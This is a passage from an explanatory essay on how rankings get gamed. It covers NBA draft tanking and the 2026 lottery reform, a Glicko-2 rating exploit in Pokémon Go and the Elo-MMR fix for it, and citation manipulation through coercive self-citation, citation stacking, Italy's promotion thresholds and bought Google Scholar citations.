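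Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points in the shorter classical games at the Total Chess event in Budapest, which left him with his lowest rating since November 2010. He remained world number one, and places in the Candidates no longer depended on ratings.

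## Rules that reward losing: the NBA draft and volatile game ratings

The chess players who gamed their ratings chose their opponents and dates carefully, but they still tried to win. Two other systems have given competitors a reason to lose. The National Basketball Association (NBA) gives its weaker teams a better chance of signing the best new players, and the Glicko-2 rating system let players of the mobile game Pokémon Go raise their ratings by losing on purpose. Both systems used informative data, since a losing record is good evidence that a team needs help, and erratic results suggest that a player's rating may be out of date.

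### Losing for a better draft pick

Each year, NBA teams take turns choosing from the young players entering the league. This process, called the draft, gives weak teams better picks to make the league more even. Early picks are very valuable because one star can transform a team. Once a team has no hope of reaching the playoffs, which decide the champion, another loss does it little harm and may improve its pick. Losing on purpose for this reason is called tanking, and teams usually do it by keeping their best players off the court.

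In *Losing to win* (2002), Taylor and Trogdon tested for tanking by comparing three seasons with different draft rules, controlling for home advantage and the quality of both teams. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* gives their main results.

| Season | Draft rule | Eliminated teams compared with playoff-bound teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Worse records earned better picks | About 2.5 times as likely to lose |
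| 1984–85 | Equal chances for all seven non-playoff teams | No statistically significant difference |
| 1989–90 | Lottery favouring worse records | More than twice as likely to lose |

Taylor and Trogdon used logistic regression, according to FanSided's *How will we know if the tanking reforms work?* (2018), so "times as likely" probably refers to odds. If so, an eliminated team in 1983–84 lost about 71 per cent of the games it would otherwise have had an even chance of losing.

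The 1984–85 season is the most revealing because eliminated teams had as little to play for as in the other two seasons, but losing didn't improve their draft position. Low morale and trying out young players therefore can't easily explain why eliminated teams lost more only when losing did improve it. One season under each rule is a small sample, though, and the 1984–85 result doesn't rule out a modest effect. Equal chances also had a drawback, as Taylor pointed out, because the best non-playoff team could now receive the first pick.

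The NBA tried a compromise in 2019, cutting the worst team's chance of the first pick from 25 to 14 per cent and giving the second- and third-worst teams the same chance, according to theScore's *NBA board approves lottery reform for 2019 draft*. Finishing last instead of second-worst had previously raised a team's chance by 5.1 percentage points, but now made no difference. However, the gain from finishing eighth-worst instead of ninth-worst rose from 1.1 to 1.5 points. The Ringer (2019) warned that middling teams had more incentive than ever to lose.

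A terrible record still helped a team in the draft. Paine estimated in *Say Goodbye To The Old NBA Draft Lottery* that the worst team's chance of landing an All-Star-level player would fall only from 34 to 27 per cent. Evan Wasch, an NBA executive, told The Ringer (2025) that nothing in the system encouraged an eliminated team to "go chase a lot of wins".

In the 2025–26 season, five teams won fewer than 18 per cent of their games after the All-Star break in February, more than in any previous season, according to WTOP's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). The NBA fined the Utah Jazz $500,000 for holding two of its top players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which Utah won. CBS Sports' *Complete history of the NBA Draft Lottery* calls tanking since 2019 "a full-blown epidemic". The flatter lottery odds may not be to blame, because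 the unusually strong 2026 draft class gave teams more to gain from a high pick.

### The 3-2-1 lottery

On 28 May 2026 the NBA's team owners voted 29 to 1 to approve a new lottery for the next three drafts. It uses 37 balls, with each team in the lottery getting one, two or three. The draw decides all 16 picks, whereas the previous lottery decided only the first four and ordered the remaining teams by record.

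How many balls a team gets depends partly on the play-in tournament. The top six teams in each of the league's two 15-team conferences go straight to the playoffs, and the next four compete for two more places. The seventh-placed team plays the eighth, and the winner qualifies. The loser then plays the winner of a game between the ninth and tenth for the remaining place.

| Finish | Balls each | Chance of first pick | Chance of a top-four pick | Chance of a top-four pick under the 2019 rules |
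|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% | 22% | 52% |
| 4th- to 10th-worst records | 3 | 8.1% | 32% | 48% to 14% |
| 9th or 10th in a conference | 2 | 5.4% | 22% | About 14% or less |
| Loser of the 7th v 8th game | 1 | 2.7% | 12% | About 14% or less |

The new chances of a top-four pick follow from the number of balls each team has. They don't account for the limits on repeat winners, which bar a team from receiving the first pick two years in a row or a top-five pick three years in a row.

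A team in the bottom three now gains a lottery ball if it wins its way out. Under the 2019 rules, climbing from third-worst to fourth-worst reduced a team's chance of the first pick. But the league softened the new penalty for finishing in the bottom three. theScore's *NBA approves lottery reform, anti-tanking measures* reports that those teams can't pick later than 12th, while every other lottery team can fall to 16th. Ignoring this protection, the average pick is 7.3 for a team with three balls and 8.9 for a team with two, so a cautious team might not mind finishing third-worst.

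An extra win or loss doesn't change a team's lottery odds if the team stays between the fourth-worst and tenth-worst positions, or if it is too far behind to escape the bottom three. The new lottery therefore removes the reward for losing at the bottom, but it rewards winning only for teams close to the bottom-three cutoff.

### Losing to miss the play-in

The reward for losing is now greatest at the play-in cutoff. A team that drops from 10th to 11th in its conference gains a lottery ball, which raises its chance of a top-four pick by about 9.5 percentage points, but it loses the chance to reach the playoffs by winning two games in a row. If its chances of winning those games are 45 per cent and 40 per cent, it would qualify 18 per cent of the time. A team that cares only about playoff places and top-four picks would then prefer to finish 11th if it values a playoff place at less than about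 half a top-four pick.

Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, expects some teams to make this choice, since teams have already dropped out of the play-in race to keep picks they would otherwise have owed to another team. A team that trades away a future pick can "protect" it, which means the team keeps the pick if it falls within an agreed range. The NBA has now banned protection for picks 12 to 15 to stop decent teams from losing on purpose to keep one.

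A team that loses the play-in game between the seventh- and eighth-placed teams keeps its lottery ball even if it wins its second play-in game and reaches the playoffs. The same team could therefore win both the championship and the first draft pick. Timothy Highley, a computer scientist who studies drafts, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had expected a rule against this.

### What the weakest teams lose

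The worst team's chance of a top-four pick has fallen from 52 to 22 per cent, and its worst possible pick has dropped from fifth to 12th. The worst team now has the same chance of the first pick as a team that makes the play-in. Highley expects the new system to end tanking but not to help a truly bad team improve.

Justin Olmanson, a professor who has proposed a different lottery, said in Scientific American's *Tanking is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?* that the plan would, ironically, ensure that the bottom three teams "are truly the weakest ones". If he is right, a terrible record will become better evidence of a terrible team, but the NBA will no longer give the team more help because of it.

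Trades further weaken the link between how bad a team is and how much the draft helps it, because a pick's odds depend on the record of the team that originally owned it. On 2 December 2026 the Houston Rockets were tied for the league's best record and also had the best chance of the first pick, at 18.8 per cent (Amico, 2026, *Rockets, tied for NBA's best record, have highest odds for No. 1*). Houston owned Phoenix's pick and had the right to swap picks with Brooklyn, which had the fourth-worst record.

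Early impressions of the 2026–27 season are favourable, but they are not strong evidence because teams tank most in the second half of a season. Bellus (2026), in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?*, noted that preseason betting suggested a more even league. Engelmann (2026), in *The Lottery Math That Could Shut Down the NBA Trade Deadline*, wrote on 1 December that more teams seemed to be trying to win than in recent years, though he called 11th in the conference the best place to finish.

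*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) suggests how to study the effect once more results are available. Researchers could compare teams on either side of the lines in the standings where the number of lottery balls changes, then repeat the comparison at places where it doesn't. If teams behave differently only where the number changes, the lottery is a likely cause.

### Can a draft help weak teams without rewarding losses?

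Munro and Banchio's *A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy* proves that no draft based only on final records can both reward poor performance and remove every incentive to tank. For example, a team that is out of playoff contention before its last game does better by losing if a worse record would improve its pick.

One way around this is to base the draft on the standings at an earlier date, before teams have given up on the playoffs. But if teams know the date, they can tank before it. Munro and Banchio propose letting the date depend on how the season unfolds. Highley, Duncan and Volkov (2026), in *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*, object that calculating the date requires knowing how much each team values the playoffs and the draft, and that some teams have a reason to tank from the first game. An early date also ignores the information in later games. Kazachkov and Vardi (2020) warn that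 attempts to discourage tanking can make the ranking of teams less accurate and so weaken the draft.

Highley and his co-authors propose basing the draft lottery on playoff results from several years. Each year, every team that misses the playoffs receives 1,000 lottery tickets, however many games it lost, and unused tickets accumulate. Winning the championship or the first pick reduces a team's total to zero, and lesser successes remove 25 to 75 per cent. A team that misses the playoffs five years in a row without winning a top-four pick has 5,000 tickets, while a team that wins the title and misses the playoffs the next year has 1,000.

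This system still favours weak teams, but an eliminated team gains nothing from an extra defeat. It responds slowly to a sudden collapse, so a former champion can be the worst team in the league and still have few tickets. It also relies on teams preferring the playoffs to the lottery, which they may not do when an exceptional player is entering the draft. For those years, Highley and colleagues propose surveying journalists about the strength of the draft class and letting some playoff teams into the lottery.

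### How losing raised a Glicko-2 rating

Glicko-2, devised by the statistician Mark Glickman, extends the Elo system by tracking each player's volatility, a measure of how erratic their results are. Higher volatility makes new results move the rating further, much as a larger K does in Elo. This makes statistical sense, because a player whose results are hard to predict may have improved or declined since the older games. According to Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, researchers have repeatedly found that tracking volatility improves predictions.

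Pokémon Go ranked players with a version of Glicko-2, and some of them found a way to exploit it. In a simplified example, a player with a true strength of 1800 always faces opponents whose current rating equals the player's. Each win adds half of K to the player's rating and each loss subtracts half of K, where K is 20 for a steady player and rises to 100 for a very erratic one.

| Step | K | Change in rating | Rating afterwards |
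|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 40 games on purpose | 20 | −400 | 1400 |
| Alternate wins and losses against weak opponents | Rises from 20 to 100 | About 0 | 1400 |
| Play honestly and win eight more games than you lose | 100 | +400 | 1800 |
| Win two more games | 100 | +100 | 1900 |

Each deliberate loss lowers the player's rating by 10 points, but each later win raises it by 50. Most of those wins are also easy, because an 1800-strength player starts by facing opponents rated 1400. The last two are harder, and the player has about a one-in-five chance of winning both. An honest player who stayed at 1800 with K at 20 would need ten more wins than losses to reach 1900, against increasingly strong opponents.

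The real system adjusts volatility gradually, so the numbers would differ, but the method is the same. A few defeats with K at 100 would bring the inflated rating down just as quickly, so the player does best to stop there, or to collect any reward for reaching a particular rating before playing again.

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) describes a similar weakness in the rating system of TopCoder, a programming-contest site. Competitors could alternate very strong and very weak performances to raise their volatility, then try their best and finish with a higher rating than if they had tried their best throughout.

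Limiting how far volatility can raise K would make the exploit less rewarding, but it would also give up some of the predictive value. Ebtekar and Liu found a way to let erratic players' ratings move faster without rewarding anyone for losing.

### Elo-MMR

Their system, Elo-MMR, rates players in contests with many competitors. It first converts a player's place in each contest into a performance score, which is roughly the rating at which that place would be expected. It then finds the rating that best balances the player's past performances. Leaving out a term that summarises older results, the rating R is the solution to

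$$\sum_k w_k \tanh\left(\frac{p_k - R}{c}\right) = 0$$

Here p_k is the player's performance in contest k, w_k is the weight on that contest, and c is a constant. Each performance pulls the rating towards itself. The tanh function makes the pull grow with distance at first and then level off, which limits the effect of one extraordinary result.

This levelling off also makes an erratic player's rating more responsive. Suppose two players have four past performances each, with c set at 200 and equal weights. Both then perform at 1900.

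| Past performances | Rating before | Rating after a 1900 performance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500, 1500, 1500, 1500 | 1500 | 1548 | 48 |
| 1100, 1100, 1500, 1500 | 1300 | 1410 | 110 |

The erratic player gains more than twice as much but still finishes 138 points behind. If that player had deliberately performed at 1100 in the first two contests, the larger gain would not have made up for the damage to their rating.

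Ebtekar and Liu prove that, in their rating system, finishing higher in any past contest can never lower a player's current rating. The theorem holds fixed which contests everyone entered, the other players' ratings and how the others finished relative to one another. A player who wants a high rating therefore never has a reason to underperform.

The proof follows the effect of one better finish. Beating more opponents raises the performance score for that contest. The higher score pulls the rating up more or down less, so the balance point moves up. The weights can't undo this because they depend on which contests the player entered, not on the results, whereas in Glicko-2 the results affect how much later games count. The player then enters the next contest with a higher rating, which slightly raises the next performance score, and the same argument applies to every later contest.

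The theorem assumes that the contests a player enters are fixed, so it doesn't address the incentive to protect a high rating by not playing, as some chess players did. It also doesn't cover opponents who agree to lose.

### How accurate Elo-MMR is

Ebtekar and Liu compared Elo-MMR with the rating systems of two programming-contest sites, Codeforces and TopCoder, and with an improved version of TrueSkill, the system Microsoft developed for the video game Halo. They used the complete contest histories of both sites up to October 2020, along with votes on posts by text-generating bots on Reddit and simulated contests. They tuned each system on the first 10 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the higher-rated competitor won or tied.

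| Contests | Codeforces system | TopCoder system | TrueSkill | Elo-MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 78.3% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 78.6% |
| TopCoder | 72.6% | 72.3% | 68.7% | 73.1% |
| Reddit bots | 61.5% | 61.4% | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Simulated | 81.7% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

The comparison with TopCoder's system is the most relevant because players can exploit the way that system tracks volatility. Elo-MMR was slightly more accurate on all three sets of real contests, so there was no sign that its protection against deliberate losing reduced accuracy. The systems also differ in other ways, so the protection may not have caused the improvement. TrueSkill's poor scores on the programming contests are less informative. Ebtekar and Liu suspect that its calculations fail when a contest has hundreds of distinct places, and in early tests it did about as well as Elo-MMR when there were fewer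 than about 60 places.

The Elo-MMR experiments didn't include Glicko-2, and Elo-MMR relies on large contests to estimate each performance precisely. The results therefore don't show how much accuracy a game of one-on-one battles, such as Pokémon Go, would keep by switching to Elo-MMR.

### Choosing opponents

Even a player who always tries to win may be able to raise their rating by choosing opponents. Bodwin and Zhang consider players whose current strength differs from their rating, perhaps because they are well rested or having a bad day. In Elo, such a player's expected gain or loss is largest against an opponent whose rating is halfway between the player's rating and current strength.

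Suppose a player rated 1500 is having a good day and playing at a strength of 1700, with K at 20. The expected gain is 5.6 points against an opponent rated 1600, but only 2.0 against one rated 1200. On a bad day, at a strength of 1300, the expected loss is 5.6 points against an opponent rated 1400 and 2.0 against one rated 1000. Choosing opponents with ratings close to 1500 on good days and far from it on bad days will therefore keep the player's rating higher than it should be.

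Bodwin and Zhang call a system opponent indifferent if the expected gain is the same against every correctly rated opponent. A straight-line prediction does this. If x is a player's rating, x* is their true strength and y is the opponent's rating, let the expected score be 0.5 + a(x − y), where a is a constant. The expected gain is then

$$K\big[(0.5 + a(x^* - y)) - (0.5 + a(x - y))\big] = Ka(x^* - x)$$

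If a 200-point advantage adds 0.25 to the expected score, the player in the example gains 5 points on average against anyone, because the opponent's rating cancels out of the calculation.

The straight line can't continue forever, because nobody can score more than 100 per cent. Suppose player A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time. On the line, A beats C every time, and would have to beat a fourth player, as far below C as C is below B, 125 per cent of the time. Bodwin and Zhang prove that no fully opponent-indifferent system can describe a game with an endless ladder of players, each clearly better than the one below. Chess has a long ladder like this, from beginners to grandmasters.

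The weaker condition therefore requires players to be indifferent only among reasonably well-matched opponents. A strong version of it leads to the straight-line model that Sonas proposed for chess in 2002. Players can still benefit from choosing opponents outside that range, as Nakamura did with the 400-point rule.

In 2002 Sonas found that the straight line fitted games between strong chess players as well as Elo's curve did, but when he included weaker players in 2011, Elo's curve fitted better. A designer can therefore use the straight line to prevent opponent selection in a league of experts with little loss of accuracy, but would lose some accuracy in a rating list that covers everyone.

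Some systems try to prevent strategic play by keeping part of the formula secret. Bodwin and Zhang note that the Universal Rating System (URS) does this, but that secrecy makes it harder for players to predict rating changes and spot mistakes.

Rating designers have found it easier than the NBA to stop rewarding losses. In a rating system, a loss only has to count as evidence of weakness, but a draft meant to help weak teams has to give them a benefit based on that evidence. To discourage tanking, the NBA had to give the teams at the bottom less help, though it could still measure team strength as accurately as before.

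## Citation counts, the impact factor and the h-index

Citation rankings use the reference lists of scientific papers, which the scientists being ranked write themselves, so they are easier to manipulate than sports rankings based on match results. Universities and funders count citations because researchers usually cite work they found useful, so a much-cited paper has probably influenced its field. But when jobs and grants depend on the count, scientists and journal editors have a reason to collect citations by means other than publishing useful work.

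### How the two measures work

A journal's impact factor for a given year is the number of citations that year to anything it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of scholarly articles it published in those two years. If a journal published 100 articles in 2024 and 2025, and papers in 2026 cite them 300 times, its 2026 impact factor is 3.0. Another 30 citations to its editorials from those two years would raise it to 3.3, because the formula includes citations to editorials without including editorials in the number of articles.

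A journal's impact factor can depend heavily on which items count as articles. A comment on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2012) quotes a 2006 editorial in *PLoS Medicine*, whose editors had discussed the journal's first impact factor with the company that calculates it. Depending on this choice, the possible values ranged from less than 3 to 11. The company denied that it negotiates over what to count.

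A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005. A scientist whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 4. Another thousand citations to the top paper wouldn't change the index, but one more to the fourth paper and two more to the fifth would raise it to 5. Hirsch wanted a measure that one famous paper couldn't dominate, but the same feature lets scientists work out which of their own papers to cite to raise their index.

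The h-index can also reverse the ranking of two scientists who make identical progress, as *Becoming metrics literate* describes. In its example, each scientist publishes two new papers that receive five citations apiece.

| Scientist | Citations before | h-index before | Citations after | h-index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| B | 5, 5 | 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 |

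### Before careers depended on the h-index

Hirsch reported in 2007 that the h-index predicted scientists' later achievements better than their total papers, total citations or average citations per paper did. *The Hirsch index* says that other researchers disagreed and preferred the average.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, tested the measure over a much longer period. They took 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and calculated each one's h-index for every year from 1990. They compared the h-index rankings with a ranking by number of awards, such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies.

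Their main statistic was Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010. That is better than it looks, because three-quarters of the researchers in the four fields had no awards and so tied for last place. Even an ideal measure would have scored only about 0.6 in physics in 2019. Across all four fields, the h-index in 2004 had a τ of 0.32 with the awards scientists had won by 2009.

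Nobody could have gamed the h-index before it was proposed in 2005, so the early figures are a fair guide to how informative it was when nothing depended on it. Incentives still had some influence on those figures, because committees had been looking at citation counts for decades.

### Editors who demand citations

In 2012, Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a survey in *Science* about editors who make authors cite the editors' own journals. They counted a request as coercive only if the editor told the author to cite the journal more without saying that the paper lacked references or suggesting particular articles or topics.

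A survey on coercive self-citation, in which editors press researchers to add citations to the editors' own journals, received 6,672 replies from researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business. According to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*, 40 per cent knew of the practice and half of those had experienced it. The Controversies blog's *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012) reported that respondents named 175 of the 832 journals in the study, one of them 49 times. Editors were more likely to pressure junior researchers than full professors. Although 86 per cent of respondents thought coercion was wrong, 57 per cent said they would add superfluous references before submitting to a journal known for coercion, and only 7 per cent would refuse an editor's request.

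Readers commenting on The Scholarly Kitchen's *When journal editors coerce authors to self cite* (2012) raised several objections. The survey asked people to recall events from the past five years, and some respondents may have misread a reasonable request or blamed a journal with a similar name. Many journals were named by only one person. An employee of the Academy of Management, which publishes two of the journals named, said their editors were shocked to be included. These objections are fair for the journals with one complaint, but they can't easily explain 49 complaints about one journal.

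People who had been coerced may also have been keener to reply. This risk applies to the larger follow-up by Fong and Wilhite (2017), *Authorship and citation manipulation in academic research*, which sent surveys to more than 110,000 scholars in 18 disciplines and received about 12,000 responses. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* reports that 14.1 per cent of those respondents had experienced coercion. Both figures are the share of respondents who encountered the practice at least once in the period, so the share of papers affected must be much lower.

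Fong and Wilhite argue that coercive citation is likely to spread within a discipline, because when one journal uses it to climb the rankings, its rivals fall unless they use it too.

### Journals that cite each other

A journal that cites itself too often is easy to spot, but citations from a cooperating journal are harder to notice, and a few papers can supply hundreds of them.

In 2010 *Medical Science Monitor* published a review article with 490 references, 445 of them to papers published in *Cell Transplantation* in 2008 and 2009, the two years that counted towards that journal's next impact factor. Three of the review's four authors were on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. Two of them published a similar review in another journal. The Scholarly Kitchen calculated that the two reviews raised the impact factor of *Cell Transplantation* from 4.082 to 6.204, so they supplied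 about a third of the citations behind the final figure. Publishing the first review cost $1,100, or about $2.50 for each citation that counted towards the impact factor.

Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor in its *Journal Citation Reports*, suspended the journals involved. A reviewer for *Medical Science Monitor* protested that the journal had accepted the article in good faith and that its own impact factor had barely moved. This is hard to reconcile with the article's other 45 references, 44 of which were to recent papers in *Medical Science Monitor*.

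Four Brazilian medical journals did something similar starting in 2009. Each published articles full of references to the others but avoided citing itself, so checks for self-citation missed the scheme. Thomson Reuters wrote a program that detected it in 2013, according to Retraction Watch. One of the editors, Maurício da Rocha e Silva, admitted the arrangement. He blamed the Brazilian agency that evaluates graduate programmes for relying too heavily on impact factors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Punishment for citation stacking*.

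Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, searched 48,821 journals for groups that cite each other far more than expected from their sizes and fields. Their algorithm found 12 of the 22 groups that the *Journal Citation Reports* had suspended, and 159 others.

Many of the others may be innocent. In one group, two crystallography journals cited a single paper in a third journal 594 times, which accounted for 22 per cent of the third journal's impact factor. The paper described widely used software, and the two journals required authors who used it to cite the paper. An honest review article can also distort an impact factor almost as much as a dishonest one. In another group, two review articles on anthropology gave 230 countable citations to other journals in the field. Without them, the impact factors of four journals would have been more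 than 26 per cent lower.

### Promotion thresholds in Italy

Italy went further than most countries in tying careers to citations. Under a 2010 law, scientists need a national qualification before they can apply for a post as associate or full professor. In the sciences, the government set thresholds for number of articles, number of citations and h-index, and self-citations counted. Candidates generally had to pass two of the three thresholds, which were initially the medians for people who already held the post. A committee then judged those who passed.

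Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response to such evaluation in Italy's citations as a whole. They compared Italy with the other ten members of the G10 group of rich countries on "inwardness", the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. This measure captures both self-citation and agreements between compatriots to cite each other. Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6 per cent in 2000 to 30.7 per cent in 2016, with most of the increase in the second half of the period.

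| Country | Rise in inwardness, 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Rise, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Average of all 11 countries | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Between 2008 and 2016 Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields.

Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for Italy's rise in inwardness. International collaboration raises inwardness, because a paper with Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries, but Italy collaborated less than the other European countries in the group, and its collaboration did not rise unusually. Italian scientists might also have moved into narrower topics that mainly interested other Italians, but it would be odd for this to happen in nearly every field at once, and only in Italy.

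The rise began around 2010, slightly before the thresholds took effect. This timing is less of a problem than it seems, because the inwardness figure for 2009 is based on later citations to papers published that year, so a change in citing habits in 2012 would affect it.

A third innocent explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the thresholds also rewarded publishing more articles, and a country that publishes more has more papers with which to cite itself. *Trends in self-citation rates in high-impact neurology, neuroscience, and psychiatry journals* found that countries where authors had written more earlier papers also had higher rates of self-citation. Inwardness can also grow quickly without Italy's rules, as it did in Germany.

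Two smaller studies that Baccini and colleagues cite give better evidence of who was gaming than national totals can. One, covering four research areas, found that self-citation rose significantly after 2010 among the scientists who needed to pass the thresholds. The other found a spike in self-citation among Italian engineers in 2013, the year of the second qualification round. Together with the national figures, these studies are strong evidence that the rule changed how Italians cited, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

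### Buying citations

Scientists can also pay for citations. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues sent a survey to more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities. Most of those who replied considered citation counts when hiring or promoting, and over 60 per cent of that group got the counts from Google Scholar, a free search engine that indexes almost anything resembling a paper.

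The researchers then invented a scientist, used a language model to write 20 papers under that name, and bought 50 citations for the profile from a company. The citations cost $300 and appeared in five papers within 40 days, according to a summary by CEF-CFR.

They also examined five real profiles with sudden jumps in citations. In the peak year, an average of 96 per cent of these authors' citations were missing from Scopus, a more selective database, compared with 43 per cent for similar authors. In 18 of 50 papers that cited them heavily, their work appeared in the reference list but not in the text.

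The purchase proves that citations are for sale, but five hand-picked profiles can't show how many scientists buy them. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that an unusual pattern isn't proof of misconduct, since one paper may cite a pioneer many times. The person who benefits may not be responsible for the citations. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reported that when researchers traced a set of fake preprints that inflated a few people's counts, those people denied any involvement.

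The trade in citations has continued. In *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, Richardson (2025) complained that the service had taken no visible action, a year after Larry became the most cited cat on Google Scholar. In 2026, ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* described sellers offering packages of 10, 25 or 50 guaranteed citations.

### Why the h-index stopped tracking awards

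In Koltun and Hafner's physics data, the correlation between the h-index and awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. They attribute the fall to a change in authorship rather than to gaming.

The highly cited physicists in the study averaged 78 co-authors per paper in 1994, 121 in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large experiments often list every member of the collaboration on every paper, and the h-index gives each of them full credit. A member of a 1,000-person collaboration who is listed on 50 of its papers, each cited 200 times, has an h-index of at least 50 regardless of what they contributed.

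Koltun and Hafner's preferred alternative, h-frac, divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. After this division, the physicist in the collaboration has 0.2 citations per paper and an h-frac of 0. A scientist with 20 papers, each with three authors and 60 citations, has an h-index and an h-frac of 20. The table gives each measure's correlation with awards in 2019, using Scopus data.

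| Field | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Biology | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Computer science | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Economics | 0.22 | 0.27 |

In the same study, when two physicists had different numbers of awards, h-frac ranked the one with more awards higher about 85 per cent of the time, while the h-index did no better than chance. The difference between the two metrics was small in economics, where teams had stayed small.

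When Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, the h-index still declined and h-frac stayed stable. They concluded that the largest collaborations are an extreme case of a general move towards bigger teams.

The stability of h-frac is also the best evidence that gaming didn't cause most of the decline. H-frac uses the same citations as the h-index, including any that authors bought, traded or gave themselves. If those citations were the main cause, dividing them by the number of authors should not have corrected the decline, unless the gaming was concentrated in papers with many authors. Koltun and Hafner didn't study self-citation, so they can't rule out a smaller effect.

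Gaming may still have contributed through "honorary" authors, who did little or none of the work. Fong and Wilhite found that adding them was common. The h-index encourages this because an extra name doesn't reduce the credit the other authors receive. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price recommended dividing the credit among a paper's authors as early as 1981, partly to deter the practice.

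Awards are also an imperfect stand-in for quality because they go mostly to individuals. A measure that gives little credit for teamwork may match them well while undervaluing people who build detectors or run large experiments. Also, h-frac did well in years when hardly anyone's job depended on it. If it became the standard, scientists would gain by leaving junior contributors off their papers. Koltun and Hafner saw no sign that h-frac penalised ordinary collaboration, and some of the physicists it ranked highest averaged four to six authors per paper. But those physicists had no reason to keep their author lists short.

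### When the ranked do the ranking

A ranking based on citations would have an incentive problem even if nobody traded or bought them. Suppose authors A, B and C are each ranked by how often the other two cite them. A has drawn on the work of B and C, who have cited no one.

| What A does | Citations to A, B and C | A's expected place |
|---|---|---|
| Cites B and C honestly | 0, 1, 1 | 3rd |
| Cites nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 2nd (random order in a three-way tie) |

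A gains a place by hiding a debt to the others. The example is a small version of one in Altman and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*. In the later version of the paper, Altman and Tennenholtz (2007) prove that a cleverer formula can't solve the problem without giving up something basic. They call a ranking incentive-compatible if nobody can change their own expected place by changing whom they cite. They also assume that everyone ties when there are no citations, and that citations sometimes affect the order. They then consider three further conditions:

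- **Monotonicity:** if everyone who cites A also cites B, then B doesn't rank below A.
- **Positive response:** an extra citation never makes an author fall behind someone they were level with or ahead of.
- **Union:** combining two groups that don't cite each other leaves the order within each group unchanged.

No incentive-compatible ranking can meet any two of these conditions. It can't meet even one of them in a stronger form, such as a version of monotonicity in which B must rank above A if B has all of A's citations and at least one more. The proof for that version needs only two authors, A and B. With no citations they tie, so each expects to finish halfway between first and second. If A then cites B, B must rank first, so A loses half a place by citing.

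Some strange rankings give no one a reason to cite dishonestly. One of Altman and Tennenholtz's ranks A, B and C equally unless A cites C, in which case C comes first, A second and B last. A's expected place is second either way, so A gains nothing by being dishonest, and no other citation affects the ranking. But B falls to last place because A cited someone else. This violates monotonicity, since neither A nor B has been cited and they should tie.

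The theorem doesn't measure how much an author can gain. In a field with thousands of scientists, leaving out one reference will hardly ever change the author's rank, though it might matter between two candidates for the same job. The theorem also covers only what one person can achieve alone. Most documented gaming involves excess citations, because editors can demand them and colleagues can trade them. Sports avoid the theorem's problem because teams don't vote on each other. Science can't easily do the same, because few people outside a field can judge the work in it.

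### Cleaning up the counts

The simplest response is to exclude self-citations. In Italy this would have removed the easiest way to meet the thresholds. But it would also discard information, since scientists who spend years on one problem have good reason to cite their own earlier results. It would also encourage people to trade citations with each other, as the Brazilian journals did, which is harder to detect.

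The publishers of the impact factor have also suspended journals from the *Journal Citation Reports*, 227 of them between 2007 and 2019. They suspended 173 for excessive self-citation and most of the rest for citation exchanges between pairs of journals. Suspension seems to deter this behaviour, because Kojaku and colleagues found no suspended group still trading citations more than a year later. But every author in a suspended journal loses the impact factor, including those who knew nothing about the scheme. One author complained on The Scholarly Kitchen of losing 60 points towards a promotion.

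Suspensions can also make honest writing less useful. Davis (2016) reports that the editors of one suspended journal apologised and promised either to stop publishing the kind of review that had led to the suspension or to move its references to an appendix. An appendix would protect the impact factor, but citation databases might then miss genuine links between papers.

Clarivate, which took over the *Journal Citation Reports* in 2016, also publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, which universities use to advertise themselves. It excluded more than 2,000 candidates from the 2024 list over suspicious publication or citation patterns, about twice as many as in 2023. In 2023 it left out mathematics because citation counts in the field are low enough for a small group to distort. This kept manipulators in the field off the list, but it also meant the list gave no information about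 honest mathematicians.

### Replacing the numbers with expert judgement

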